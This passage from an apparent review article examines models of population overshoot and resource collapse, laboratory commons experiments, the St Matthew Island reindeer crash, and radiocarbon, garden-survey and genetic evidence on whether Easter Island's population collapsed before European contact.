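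Scarcity can reduce harvesting by causing conflict. *Economics and the Easter Island Metaphor*, a review of this literature by Dalton, Coats and Taylor, describes a model by Maxwell and Reuveny in which hungry people fight over food. Fighting kills people and takes labour away from the harvest, which relieves pressure on the resource, though it may also damage regrowth.

### How early and how strict rules must be

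Pezzey and Anderies also add a tax on the harvest and return the revenue to everyone in equal shares. On an island without money, the tax represents taboos or social pressure. The tax rate rises with the population, reaching half its maximum at 4,000 people and almost its full maximum at 6,000.

If people have no minimum need, a maximum tax of 100 percent removes nearly all the overshoot. In the same equations, the population settles at about 4,100 instead of climbing to 10,200 and then falling to 4,790. The tax works by ending population growth while the forest is still plentiful. With 10,500 units of forest standing, the full tax cuts each person's harvest from 0.042 to 0.026 units a decade, barely above the 0.025 at which the population stops growing.

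The maximum tax has to be about 300 percent when s is 0.015 and about 600 percent when s is 0.02. Pezzey and Anderies conclude that greater subsistence needs call for more drastic institutions. However, the tax rates exaggerate the difference, because the tax affects only what people harvest above the subsistence minimum. At the same forest stock, the three taxes cut the total harvest by about 38, 45 and 49 percent.

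In Brander and Taylor's run, a limit on harvesting can prevent an eventual fall in population only if it starts before about the year 965, when the population passes 4,800, the most that the forest can feed indefinitely. That is more than two centuries before the population peaks, and over four-fifths of the forest is still intact. A later limit can still make the fall smaller and save more of the forest.

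A strict, fixed rule works much less well than one that responds to conditions. A fixed rule would have to cut the harvest by 43 percent from the day the settlers landed to eliminate the oscillation. The population would then grow by less than 1 percent a decade and end up at about 1,500 people.

Private ownership can also restrain harvesting, since an owner who leaves a tree standing can expect to benefit from it later. Coats and Dalton (2000), in *Could institutional reform have saved Easter Island?*, added a parameter for how far private property rights govern the resource. Moving this parameter from open access towards private ownership damped the model's cycles of feast and famine.

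Private ownership of one resource can also speed up the loss of another that remains open to all. Dalton and colleagues describe a model by D'Alessandro in which farmland cannot be exhausted but palms can. If a few people own the farmland and spend their rents on luxuries made from palm wood, the palms are more likely to disappear than if ownership is widespread.

*Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2016) models people who each harvest a resource until another unit is no longer worth the effort. Open access works as well as the best collective plan if total demand is below the resource's maximum regrowth. Above that threshold, people exhaust the resource in a finite time, even when preserving it would be in their common interest. Population growth, drought or easier harvesting can each take a society past the threshold, so a custom of free access may work well for centuries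 before it becomes ruinous.

Rules can limit births instead. *Resource Use, Institutions, and Sustainability* (Erickson and Gowdy, 2000) compares Easter Island with Tikopia, a Pacific island whose customs led to zero population growth. According to Dalton and colleagues, Tikopia's population held at about 1,000, and the chief issued a yearly proclamation calling for no further growth. A smaller f has a similar effect in the equations, because the population stops growing at a larger forest stock.

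### When the best plan still leads to decline

Far-sighted management does not guarantee a steady population. *The fate of Easter Island* (Good and Reuveny, 2006) modelled islanders with complete property rights, or with a social planner who looks infinitely far ahead. A boom and bust still occurred, according to the summary in *Coupled Societies are More Robust Against Collapse* (Roman, Bullock and Brede, 2016). *On the Collapse of Historical Civilizations* (Good and Reuveny, 2009) applied similar methods to four historical societies and concluded that their collapses "may have been socially optimal".

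An "optimal" plan here is one that achieves the highest possible score on some measure of well-being over time. One reason such a plan can include decline is discounting, which gives future well-being less weight. Dasgupta and colleagues state the usual rule that running down a resource is optimal if even a small stock grows more slowly than the discount rate. In Brander and Taylor's run, Easter Island's forest regrows by at most 0.4 percent a year. At a discount rate of 1 percent, a unit of forest left standing for a decade grows by at most about 4 percent, while the value the planner places on a given amount of wood falls by almost 10 percent. The slow regrowth that causes the overshoot therefore also makes conservation look like a bad investment. The rule assumes that scarce trees take no more labour to harvest than plentiful ones. In Brander and Taylor's model they do take more, which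 protects part of the forest.

The score also depends on how people are counted. Brander and Taylor's unmanaged island has about 5.6 million person-years of life between 900 and 1700, compared with about 3.3 million if the population were held at 4,100. A planner who adds up everyone's well-being might choose the boom, but one who wants no generation to live through a famine would reject it. Pezzey and Anderies list several goals, including total well-being, well-being per person and a population that never declines, without settling on one.

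A finding that a collapse was optimal is therefore not evidence that the people involved planned it or would have accepted it. Good and Reuveny also report that the path to equilibrium is more sensitive to the assumptions than the equilibrium itself. This matters because a collapse is part of the path.

### A forest that cannot always recover

A thinned forest may lose its soil to erosion and go on shrinking even if people stop cutting. Taylor (2009), in *Environmental crises*, the published text of the Innis Lecture, represents this with a tipping point T, below which regrowth is negative:

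dR/dt = g(R − T)(1 − R/K) − GaNR.

G stands for governance. It is 1 under open access, and 0.8 if rules cut everyone's harvest by a fifth.

On a graph with forest stock on the horizontal axis and population on the vertical axis, settlers start at the bottom right, with a full forest and few people. They move up and to the left as they multiply and clear trees. A dividing line starts on the horizontal axis at the stock T, rises to the right and eventually bends back down. Societies below the line end up at a steady state with people and trees, while those above it lose the whole forest and then die out.

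Better governance moves the steady state to the right, away from T, and raises the dividing line. A society that was above the old line may then be below the new one with the same population and forest. Taylor notes that such a rescue works only while the stock is above T. It may have to be harsh, because by then there are far more people than the forest can support.

In a numerical solution with Brander and Taylor's other values, 40 initial settlers and T at 20 percent of the maximum stock, the forest falls to about 3,500 units, or 29 percent of its maximum, and then recovers. If T is 25 percent, the population peaks at about 9,300 and the stock falls below the tipping point shortly before 1600. The forest then takes several centuries to disappear, while the population shrinks by 5 to 10 percent a decade. With the same T, cutting the harvest by a fifth from the start limits the population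 peak to about 5,500, and the forest never falls below half its maximum.

In the 25 percent case, the equilibrium is stable, but the first boom carries the society over the dividing line. With a higher tipping point, the equilibrium becomes unstable, so even a society very close to it drifts away, and almost every starting point leads to extinction. Taylor proves that this happens when the equilibrium stock R* is below √(TK). ρ then exceeds 1, meaning that a 1 percent loss of forest cuts regrowth by more than 1 percent but the harvest by only 1 percent. For Easter Island's values, T must be above 27 percent of K, which Taylor rounds to about 30 percent. If harvests were cut by a fifth, T would have to be above 42 percent of K.

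The danger zone begins at √(TK), well above the tipping point T. If the forest cannot recover below a quarter of its maximum stock K, the danger zone begins at half the maximum. People who watched only for the point at which the forest stops regrowing would notice the danger far too late.

Taylor was not satisfied with a theory that needs such a large tipping point, and added a feedback through the rest of the economy. If environmental damage hurts farming more than logging, for example, it drives farmers into logging, and the harvest falls less than the forest does. In 100,000 simulations with randomly drawn workforce sizes, strong feedback and a tipping point of only 4 percent left most economies with a moderate stock, while the rest lost the whole stock and none ended up in between. Weak feedback with the same tipping point did not produce this split. No comparable estimate of T exists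 for a past society's forest and soil, so the model shows how a modest disturbance could lead to extinction, but not that this ever happened.

### Better tools or faster regrowth

In Brander and Taylor's model, steadily improving harvesting tools eventually leave fewer trees and fewer people, while faster regrowth supports more people on the same forest stock. The booms and busts around equilibrium fade at a rate proportional to gR*/K, where g is the forest's regrowth rate, R* its equilibrium stock and K its carrying capacity. Better harvesting tools lower R*, so the swings take longer to fade, while faster regrowth makes them fade sooner.

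Reuveny and Decker (2000) simulated technological progress in both harvesting and resource regrowth in *Easter Island*. Dalton and colleagues report that gradually slowing progress in harvesting made the fluctuations larger than in the original run, while exponential progress wiped out the population. Progress in regrowth stabilised the resource, and the population either levelled off or kept growing. Lower fertility led to smaller fluctuations, fewer people and a larger forest. Reuveny and Decker thought lowering fertility was more promising than technology.

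In these runs technology improves on a fixed schedule. Boserup and the economist Julian Simon argued that people innovate in response to scarcity, and that larger populations produce more ideas. Decker and Reuveny built these ideas into a later version in 2005, and the island still collapsed. The only steady states left in that version have no people and either no forest or a fully regrown one.

Ownership influences which technology people develop. Dalton, Coats and Asrabadi argued in 2005 that nobody gains much by improving the regrowth of a forest that anyone may cut, whereas a better axe benefits its user at once. In their simulations, private property shifted effort towards regrowth and reduced the cycles. Open access can therefore both encourage overharvesting and steer invention towards tools that make it worse.

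### Neighbours who share people and resources

Roman and colleagues asked what would have happened if Easter Island had had a sister island. Their model of a single society includes stored goods, which lower the death rate. In this model, an isolated society reaches a steady state if its harvest rate is no more than 2.8 times the lowest rate at which people can feed themselves. At higher rates, it goes through repeated booms and population crashes. They put Easter Island's rate at 3.6 times the minimum.

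They then linked it to an island with a rate of 1.8. In each run, 10 percent of the difference in population moved to the emptier island every year. In some runs, 1 percent of the difference in natural resources also moved, with or without 10 percent of the difference in goods. Every combination stabilised both societies. When both islands had rates above 2.8, their societies generally crashed together.

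The average of 3.6 and 1.8 is 2.7, just under the critical value. With migration alone, the rescue works roughly when the islands' average harvest rate is below 3, as if they were one society with an intermediate rate. Exchanging resources widens the safe range.

Rescuing the other island leaves the restrained island with a smaller average population than it would have had alone. Roman and colleagues also tried a version in which people move towards wealth instead of empty land. When resources moved too, everyone left the restrained island for the one that harvested twice as intensively. Both societies count as saved in the sense that neither suffers further crashes, even though the restrained island is empty.

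The flows are also very large. If one island had 10,000 people and the other 5,000, about 500 would cross the sea every year. If one island had 3,000 more units of natural resources than the other, 30 units would cross each year, while an island's forest and soil regrow by at most 12. Such exchange is easier to imagine between neighbouring valleys, but even there the benefit is uncertain. In a three-region model of the prehistoric American Southwest, Anderies and Hegmon found that migration hardly changed the equilibrium.

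Links can also transmit demand, which these runs leave out. Taylor attributes the slaughter of the American bison largely to a tanning method invented in Europe and to the international market for hides. The Great Plains had 10 to 15 million bison around 1870, but only about 100 were left in the wild by the mid-1880s. Foreign buyers did not depend on the herds for food, so their numbers did not fall when the bison disappeared. In an isolated society, starvation eventually reduces the harvest, but trade can remove that limit. War can also spread collapse. Pezzey and Anderies suggest that an overshooting society might conquer a more restrained neighbour at its peak population and use up the neighbour's resources too.

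| Changed assumption | What changes in the equations | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum need for food | The harvest falls more slowly than the stock | Higher peak and deeper crash; endless cycles if the need is large |
| Harvest limits that tighten with population | a falls as N rises | Little overshoot if they start early; a smaller decline if they start late |
| Private ownership | Owners weigh future harvests | Weaker cycles, unless owners discount the future faster than the resource regrows |
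| Tipping point | Regrowth is negative below T | Extinction becomes possible, and almost certain if R* is below √(TK) |
| Better harvesting tools | a rises | Less forest and longer-lasting swings; eventually fewer people |
| Faster regrowth | g rises | More people and weaker swings |
| Lower fertility | f falls | Fewer people, more forest and weaker swings |
| Migration and exchange | People, resources or goods flow between two societies | Both stabilise if one is restrained enough; both crash if neither is |
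| Outside demand | The harvest no longer depends only on local people | Depletion can continue after local people run short |

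## Tests of the assumptions: experiments on shared resources and animal population crashes

Unless a modeller adds rules, these models assume that people harvest without restraint and that the population keeps growing until food runs short. Researchers have tested the first assumption by paying people for what they take from a shared stock. The most direct evidence on the second comes from animals released on islands with plenty of food and no predators.

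### Harvesting without restraint

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, reported some of the first laboratory experiments on shared resources. Participants who decided alone and anonymously overharvested heavily, as the theory of open access predicts. Talking face to face reduced overharvesting, even though individual choices stayed secret and promises were not binding. Groups whose members could pay to fine one another also earned more before fees and fines were deducted, but these often exceeded the gain. Groups made a net gain when they could talk and decide whether to have fines and how large to make them.

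Those experiments tested restraint but not depletion, because the resource did not shrink from one round to the next. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, added a stock that runs down and regrows. Groups of five moved figures around a computer grid of 841 cells and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. The grid began with 210 tokens, and the number of new ones depended on how many were left. The best strategy was to keep about half the cells full for most of the four-minute period and strip the grid just before the end, which would earn a group about 665 tokens.

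In the experiment, 33 groups each played six periods. Groups that began without any way to talk or punish emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the second and third periods, so they did not learn restraint from experience. They typically collected fewer than 300 tokens. When participants could exchange text messages before a period, the harvest rose by about 90 tokens, and by more with practice. Many groups agreed to leave the grid alone for a set time so it could fill up. Groups that had started with messaging kept earning more after they lost it.

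Punishment was much less effective. A participant could spend one token to deduct two from someone else. When participants could not send messages, these fines made no measurable difference to the total harvest, and people who were fined behaved no differently from anyone else. Janssen and colleagues suggest that the people fined could not tell whether they were being punished for harvesting too much, too fast or in the wrong place.

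These results support the open-access assumption for strangers who cannot talk to one another, but villagers who share an island for centuries know each other and can talk. Field studies have found many communities that made their own rules for forests, pastures and fisheries, and others that failed to. Ostrom writes in *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her 2009 Nobel lecture, that large studies of Nepalese irrigation systems and of forests challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do. A modeller who assumes unrestrained harvesting therefore needs evidence for it from the society being modelled.

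The experiments cannot test Brander and Taylor's argument that Easter Island's forest shrank too slowly for anyone to see the need for rules, because the participants watched the tokens disappear within seconds.

### When only later generations benefit

Participants who left tokens on the grid could hope to collect more later. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) removed that incentive in its Intergenerational Goods Game. Each "generation" of five people receives a pool of 100 units, from which each person can take up to 20. If they take no more than half in total, the pool refills for another five people. If they take more, all later generations get nothing. The game has an 80 percent chance of continuing after each generation, so it lasts five generations on average. If every generation takes exactly half, the average total is 250 units, compared with 100 if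 the first group takes everything, but the people who hold back get none of the gain.

Without any rule, only four of the 18 games that went on to a second generation still had a full pool. Two pools were left in the third generation and none in the fourth. Yet 68 percent of the participants had taken no more than their fair share of ten units.

In another twenty games, each person voted by proposing an amount, and all five received the median proposal. Every pool lasted until its game ended, in one case after twelve generations. The share of people who chose ten units or fewer rose to 88 percent. Hauser and colleagues explain that voting lets a majority overrule greedy members and reassures people who will hold back only if others do.

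A simple calculation separates the two effects. It assumes that people choose independently and that, without a vote, the pool survives only if all five take a fair share. Under the median rule, it survives if at least three choose a fair share.

| People willing to take a fair share | Rule | Chance that one generation preserves the pool | Chance that the pool lasts 15 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
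| 68% | Individual choice | 15% | Below 0.1% |
| 68% | Median vote | 81% | 4% |
| 88% | Individual choice | 53% | Below 0.1% |
| 88% | Median vote | 99% | 81% |

Majority rule alone would save most pools for one generation, but hardly any for fifteen. Surviving that long requires a near-perfect success rate in each generation, which takes both the vote and the change in attitude. The last figure is close to the 84 percent that Hauser and colleagues obtained by resampling their participants' decisions. When the vote bound only three of the five members, resampling gave 1.5 percent.

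Voting also became less reliable when generations had to give up more to preserve the pool. Each ten-point cut in the share of the pool that a generation could safely take lowered the chance that the pool would be preserved by about 15 percentage points.

In a later experiment, voting still preserved the pool when participants were unsure how much restraint it required (Balmford, Madeleine and Hauser 2023). Bayle (2026) ran a version of the game outside the laboratory and compared generations of one person with generations of three who decided at the same time. The results indicate that people who care about the future can still exhaust the resource because they fail to coordinate with their contemporaries. This fits the arithmetic above, since a lone decision-maker has no contemporaries who might take too much. In *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability* (Halali and Perez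 2025), participants widely supported a mechanism that let one generation commit later ones to cooperate, despite its cost.

All these games have a fixed number of players, which limits what they can show about overshoot. In the standard version, five people can each take a fair share of ten units, but a sixth person taking ten would destroy the pool. Similarly, a society that strictly limits each person's harvest could still overshoot if it doesn't tighten those limits as its population grows.

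### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 24 female and five male reindeer on St Matthew, an island of 332 square kilometres in the Bering Sea, as an emergency food supply for a radio station. The men soon left. The biologist David Klein estimated that there were 1,350 reindeer in 1957 and counted 6,000 from helicopters in the summer of 1963. He found only 42 reindeer on his next visit in 1966.

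Klein's 1968 paper, which Lee (2023) reproduced in *Note to File*, reports that the reindeer found thick mats of lichen, their main winter food, when they arrived on St Matthew. On a neighbouring island without reindeer, the mats were 8 to 12 centimetres deep. By 1963, those on St Matthew's old winter ranges were seldom deeper than one centimetre and consisted mostly of loose fragments. The reindeer had turned to willows, sedges and grasses. Adults weighed about 40 percent less than in 1957, which was still about the weight of reindeer in domestic herds.

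Nearly all of the reindeer died in the late winter of 1963–64. Their bones had no fat left in the marrow, a sign of starvation. All but one of the 42 survivors were female, and the male was small and probably infertile. No calves from the years since the crash had survived. Klein's party shot ten of the survivors as specimens, including the only male it found, and by the early 1980s the island had no reindeer.

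The population collapsed, then died out from a separate cause. The remaining animals were well fed in 1966, with females heavier than before the crash, but they could not breed. Models that track only total numbers would have predicted a recovery.

### Hunger or snow

Klein blamed a combination of overgrazed lichen, competition for what remained, the animals' poor condition after a crowded summer, and extreme weather. Snow in early 1964 was deeper than in any of the previous twenty years at the two nearest weather stations with long records, each about 400 kilometres away. According to the UAF Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*, Klein and two climatologists later reconstructed that winter and found almost constant windstorms in February and March, as well as record snow.

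Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005), in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, argued that the weather was decisive and that the herd would have crashed even with abundant lichen. If food had been short, fewer calves should have survived in the years before the crash. Klein had reported such a fall, from 75 calves per 100 cows in 1957 to 60 in 1963, but Miller and colleagues found that the 1957 figure came from a small, unrepresentative sample. The full estimate for that year was also 60. Between 1957 and 1963 the herd grew by an average of 28 percent a year, close to the fastest rate known for the species. They also noted that the caribou population on Canada's Bathurst Island fell by 83 percent in the winter of 1996–97, even though there were only about three animals per hundred square kilometres.

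The corrected calf figures weaken the claim that hunger was already limiting the herd. Crashes at low density show that herds can crash without crowding, but crowding may still have raised the death toll on St Matthew. Some of the snow records come from St Paul Island, and Klein points out that a much sparser reindeer herd there survived the same winter well. Conditions may have been worse on St Matthew, which is farther north, but nobody was there to measure the snow or ice.

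*Climate, snow, ice, crashes, and declines in populations of reindeer and caribou* (2010) examined 31 declines of 25 to 99 percent and concluded that crowding and weather together explain them best. Rain that falls on snow and freezes does less harm on Svalbard when few reindeer are competing for food, according to *More frequent extreme climate events stabilize reindeer population dynamics*.

The models leave out unusually harsh seasons. Even with no food at all, the populations in Brander and Taylor's model and in HANDY shrink by at most 4 percent a year, whereas St Matthew Island lost 99 percent of its reindeer in one winter. A model that averages the food supply over years can therefore show a gradual decline, or none, when one severe season would be enough to make a real population crash.

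### How common overshoot is in animals

The St Matthew population was counted too few times to establish the shape of the curve. Forsyth and Caley (2006), in *Testing the Irruptive Paradigm of Large-Herbivore Dynamics*, compared four models with longer records of seven populations of sheep, wild goats, deer and reindeer. Five of the populations had been introduced to new land, and hunting or removal of the other two had stopped or been greatly reduced. One model was a version of the logistic equation without a delay. In another, growth depended on the size of the population some years earlier. In the other two, the animals began with a surplus of food and gradually used it up.

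Models that allow overshoot fitted six of the seven populations best. The exception was the red deer on the Scottish island of Rum, which had lived there before the culling stopped and had probably already eaten any surplus food. For three of the other six, the best estimate of the delay was between eight and twelve years.

This is good evidence that animals often overshoot after reaching new land, but weaker evidence for the mechanism, because none of the studies measured the food supply. Forsyth and Caley also warn that biologists may be more likely to publish a dramatic boom and bust than an uneventful record. Introduced reindeer on South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, apparently levelled off at about 4,000. Clutton-Brock, Illius and colleagues note in *Stability and Instability in Ungulate Populations* (1997) that many populations of large mammals are stable from year to year.

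### From games and reindeer to human societies

The reindeer population on St Matthew doubled every two and a half years, while the settlers in Brander and Taylor's model took almost eighty years to double at their fastest. Two decades after the crash, lichen on the island had regrown to only a tenth of its original mass, so the reindeer outpaced their food far more than people would outpace even a slow-growing palm forest. Well-fed reindeer also breed whenever they can, whereas people can postpone marriage or space out births when land is short, as the Tikopians did.

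Reindeer can store food only as body fat, whereas a village with a granary can survive a winter that would kill a herd, although reserves can make overshoot worse, as they do in the HANDY model. People can also fish, farm more intensively, trade or leave. Reindeer normally migrate when they have grazed an area down, but the sea prevented that on St Matthew, so the island is a better comparison for an isolated human society than for one with neighbours.

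The games involve people, but the stakes are tiny. Participants in the Intergenerational Goods Game received 50 cents for turning up and could earn at most another dollar. They could not go hungry if they took too little, so the game cannot test Pezzey and Anderies's assumption that hungry people harvest harder. Nearly half of those who tried a quiz on the rules failed it, and Hauser and colleagues excluded them. Unlike islanders harvesting a forest, the remaining participants knew exactly how much they could take without destroying the pool.

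Being able to switch foods does not always protect a population. The St Matthew herd switched to other plants as the lichen disappeared, and it kept growing. If Klein is right that the loss of lichen made the last winter deadlier, the other plants allowed thousands more animals to be born while the lichen they would need that winter was disappearing.

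## Easter Island: what the field evidence says about the models' main case

According to the ecocide hypothesis, which Jared Diamond made famous in *Collapse*, the Rapanui, the people of Easter Island (Rapa Nui), caused their own population to collapse before Europeans arrived. In the usual version, as Moreno-Mayar and colleagues summarise it, the Rapanui felled the forest and destroyed much of the wildlife to support their statue building and a population of about 15,000. Shortages then led to famine, war and cannibalism, and in the 1600s the population crashed and statue carving abruptly stopped. European visitors in the 1700s estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000, which would mean a loss of 80 to 90 percent.

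The modellers adopted much of this history but used earlier dates. Merico notes that in most models settlers arrive between 400 and 800 and the collapse comes between 1200 and 1500, at least a century earlier than in the ecocide hypothesis.

| | Ecocide hypothesis | Record used by Brander and Taylor | Record used by Bologna and Flores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Dates vary | About 400 | About 400 |
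| Peak population | About 15,000 | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Date of the peak | Before the 1600s | About 1400 | About 1300 |
| Role of the forest | Its loss causes shortages | Source of food, together with soil | Almost the only resource |

Some modellers still start from this history. *The Story about One Island and Four Cities* (2023) assumes that a population of about 10,000 collapsed suddenly and violently.

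Researchers agree that the island lost its palm forest, but they disagree about how many people lived there, whether the population fell before the first European visit in 1722, and whether the loss of the forest contributed to any decline.

### A later landing

Recent estimates date the island's settlement to between about 1150 and 1280. Marshall (2026), in *What really happened on Easter Island?*, reports that some researchers argue for an earlier and perhaps intermittent human presence from about 800. Occasional early visits would make little difference to the models, which require a population that stays and grows.

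The later date leaves much less time for growth. In Brander and Taylor's model the population never grows by more than 0.92 percent a year, so 40 people who landed in 1200 could have at most about 1,600 descendants by 1600. To reach 15,000 by then, the population would have to grow by an average of 1.5 percent a year.

Small groups on empty land can grow that fast. The archaeologist Terry Hunt, a leading critic of the ecocide hypothesis, assumed growth of 3 percent a year in a reconstruction that levels off at about 4,000 people. Merico points out that Hunt took this rate from studies of Ice Age hunter-gatherers, and that it is unclear what evidence from the island supports the plateau. Late settlement is therefore compatible with a large population before 1600, but it rules out the history that Brander and Taylor simulated, which requires the extra eight centuries.

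### Radiocarbon dates as a census

Nobody counted the islanders before 1722, so archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon dates as a stand-in for population size. More people light more fires and discard more rubbish, which should leave more charcoal and bone to date. Each measurement gives a range of possible calendar years, some more probable than others. Archaeologists add up these probabilities across all the samples to get a summed probability distribution, and read the height of its curve as relative population size.

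The curve can rise and fall even if the population was steady. Chance has a large effect when there are few dates, and so does the conversion from radiocarbon years to calendar years. Laboratories convert dates with a calibration curve because the amount of radiocarbon in the air has varied over time. Where the calibration curve is steep, a wide range of radiocarbon ages corresponds to only a few calendar years, and the probabilities bunch together. The bunching is stronger if researchers normalise the dates, scaling each one so that its probabilities add up to one. The calibration curve for the Southern Hemisphere is steep between about 1375 and 1500 and then flattens out, which can make a steady population look as if it boomed and then crashed.

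Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, found a rise and fall at about that time and interpreted it as a real change in population. They summed 244 dates from 95 sites and identified two declines before European contact, from 1430 to 1550 and from 1640 to 1700. When they fitted logistic models to the curve, a model with a constant carrying capacity explained 61 percent of the variation. Models in which the carrying capacity varied with the share of palm pollen in lake mud or with an index of El Niño and La Niña conditions explained about 90 percent.

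DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, replied that the first decline was probably an artefact of calibration. They also objected that Lima and colleagues had treated one settlement, Anakena, as about 15 separate sites, and had included some 70 dates from ceremonial sites, which may reflect building activity more than population.

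DiNapoli and colleagues kept 201 radiocarbon dates from houses and places where people produced or prepared food. They compared four models of logistic population growth. In one, the carrying capacity was constant, and in the others it could change with palm cover, climate or both. For each model, they tried 250,000 combinations of starting population, growth rate and environmental effects. Each combination gave a population curve, from which they drew 110 simulated radiocarbon dates, taking more from years with more people. They added realistic measurement errors, calibrated the dates and summed them. For each model, they kept the 1,000 combinations whose results came closest to the curve from the real dates.

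All four models showed growth from settlement until 1722. The dips in the real curve were no larger than those that chance and calibration produced in the simulations. But the four models fitted about equally well, so the data could not show whether deforestation or climate had affected the population. Both estimated effects were close to zero, with ranges that included harm and benefit.

None of the four models includes the delayed overshoot of Brander and Taylor's equations. In all four, the population can fall only if the pollen or climate record lowers the carrying capacity. An earlier study by the archaeologist Mara Mulrooney partly fills this gap. She simulated the dates that a collapse around 1680 would produce and found that the dates from real settlements did not match.

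A rough calculation suggests that these methods could easily miss a halving of the population. The 110 dates cover 650 years, or about 17 per century, and a count of 17 typically varies by about 4 by chance. If the population halved, the next century would leave eight or nine dates, give or take 3. The expected drop is only 1.7 times its random error, and calibration blurs the dates, making the drop even harder to detect. A fall to 15 percent of the population's earlier size, as in the ecocide hypothesis, would leave only two or three dates and would be hard to miss. DiNapoli and colleagues write that their results "falsify" claims of a population decline before contact, which is reasonable for a crash but too strong for a modest decline.

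Lima and colleagues defended their sample by noting that it has about as many dates per unit area as a study of Britain and Ireland. But random error depends on the total number of dates, and Easter Island has far fewer.

### Gardens and the size of the population

Most scholars think the population peaked at under 20,000, according to the anthropologist Seth Quintus (Taipei Times, 2024). Puleston and colleagues (2017) estimated that the island's farmland could feed about 3,500 people if the soil supplied little nitrogen to crops and 17,500 if it supplied a lot. Europeans found a few thousand people at most, so a peak near the higher figure would imply a large decline before they arrived.

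Both figures depend on the area of rock gardens. The Rapanui covered fields with stones or mixed broken rock into the soil, which kept it moist, evened out its temperature and added minerals. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, trained a computer to recognise the gardens in satellite images that included shortwave infrared light, which distinguishes kinds of rock and soil better than visible light. They found only 0.76 square kilometres of gardens. An earlier satellite survey gave an estimate of about 4 to 21 square kilometres, but this wrongly included some roads and lava flows.

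From this area, Davis and colleagues calculated that the gardens could feed at most 3,901 people on sweet potatoes, and about 2,000 on average across six assumptions about soil and fallow periods. Adding 50% for fish and other crops brought the average to about 3,000, close to what early European visitors reported.

These population figures are ten times too high by the paper's own method. An area of 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but the calculation uses 760. With the highest-yielding assumption, 5.09 tonnes of sweet potatoes per hectare, the corrected result is

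5.09 × 76 × 2,809 / 2,785 ≈ 390 people,

where 2,809 is the number of kilocalories a day from one tonne a year and 2,785 is one person's daily need. The average across the six cases falls to about 200, and the allowance for other food raises it to 300.

Since about 3,000 people did live on the island, they must have grown most of their food outside the surveyed gardens, or the survey must have missed most of the gardens. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that the satellite could not detect small plots, and that the modern town and its fields may cover others, although they doubt that much has disappeared. Some of the surviving gardens may also date from different centuries. The survey still weakens the case for 17,500 people, which assumed more than 30 square kilometres of gardens, but it doesn't independently support a figure of 3,000.

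### Fifteen genomes

Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 Rapanui whose remains collectors had taken to France in 1877 and 1935. These people were born around 1800 on average, late enough for their DNA to carry traces of any population crash in the 1600s, but before the slave raids and smallpox of the 1860s.

The method relies on the reshuffling of chromosomes. Parents pass on a new mixture of their two copies of each chromosome, so genetic variants that began on the same chromosome become separated over the generations. In a small population, people share many recent ancestors, so variants stay associated more often than chance would predict. Associations between distant parts of a chromosome break up quickly and therefore reflect recent generations, while those between neighbouring parts can reflect much older ones. Measuring associations at different distances gives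 an estimate of effective population size over time.

The estimated size was smallest about 28 generations, or 800 years, before these people were born, and then rose steadily. Since more than one history could produce such a curve, the researchers also simulated genomes under many histories. Each simulated population shrank when the island was settled and could shrink again later. The researchers varied the date and depth of both declines and the growth rate afterwards. They then analysed the simulated genomes in the same way as the real ones.

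The best-matching history had no second fall. Histories in which only 10 to 50 percent of the population survived a second fall did not fit. A separate comparison, based on stretches of DNA that were identical on both copies of a chromosome, was less sensitive and ruled out only falls that left 20 percent or less of the population.

The formula for the inbreeding coefficient F, from the discussion of minimum viable populations, shows why a milder fall is hard to detect. Suppose the effective population size was 500 until the early 1600s, and the 15 people were born six generations later. Without a crash, F would rise by 0.6 percentage points over those generations. If the population fell to three-quarters of its size and stayed there, F would rise by 0.8 points, only 0.2 points more. A lasting fall to half would raise F by 1.2 points, and a lasting fall to a tenth would raise it by 5.9 points,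 about ten times the rise without a crash.

The results therefore rule out the ecocide crash, in which at most a fifth of the population would have survived, but not a loss of a quarter or a third. A decline spread over several centuries is also harder to judge, because the simulated population grew again after each fall.

The best-fitting growth rates were below 0.3 percent a year, which seems inconsistent with the archaeology. At 0.3 percent, a population would only quadruple between 1250 and 1722, so reaching 3,000 would take more than 700 settlers. DiNapoli and colleagues' radiocarbon models suggest about 0.8 percent a year, enough for a few dozen settlers to grow to 3,000. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues warn that their curves show relative changes in effective population size and cannot be converted into a number of people, so their growth rate probably shouldn't be taken literally either.

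The low point also falls around the year 1000, somewhat before the island was settled, and earlier voyages may have contributed to it. *Native Hawaiians Descend From a Group of 'Ultravoyagers'* (Bassi, 2026) reports that a 2026 study of more than 1,000 living Polynesians found Easter Islanders and Native Hawaiians to be each other's closest relatives. The same study traced both groups to the island of Mangareva and found founding bottlenecks stronger than those of the Finns or the Amish, according to Anthropology.net's *Polynesian Founder Effects* (2026). Low genetic diversity on Easter Island is therefore not evidence of a later collapse there.

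The genetic evidence is especially valuable because a different group of researchers produced it. DiNapoli, Hunt and the archaeologist Carl Lipo, a long-standing critic of the ecocide hypothesis, co-wrote both the radiocarbon study and the garden survey.

### A drought from about 1550

The models hold the climate constant, which for a long time seemed consistent with the evidence. A 2011 analysis of climate simulations found no significant change around the island in the centuries before industrialisation. But *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* (Stein, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs rainfall from the island's sediments and finds a long drought.

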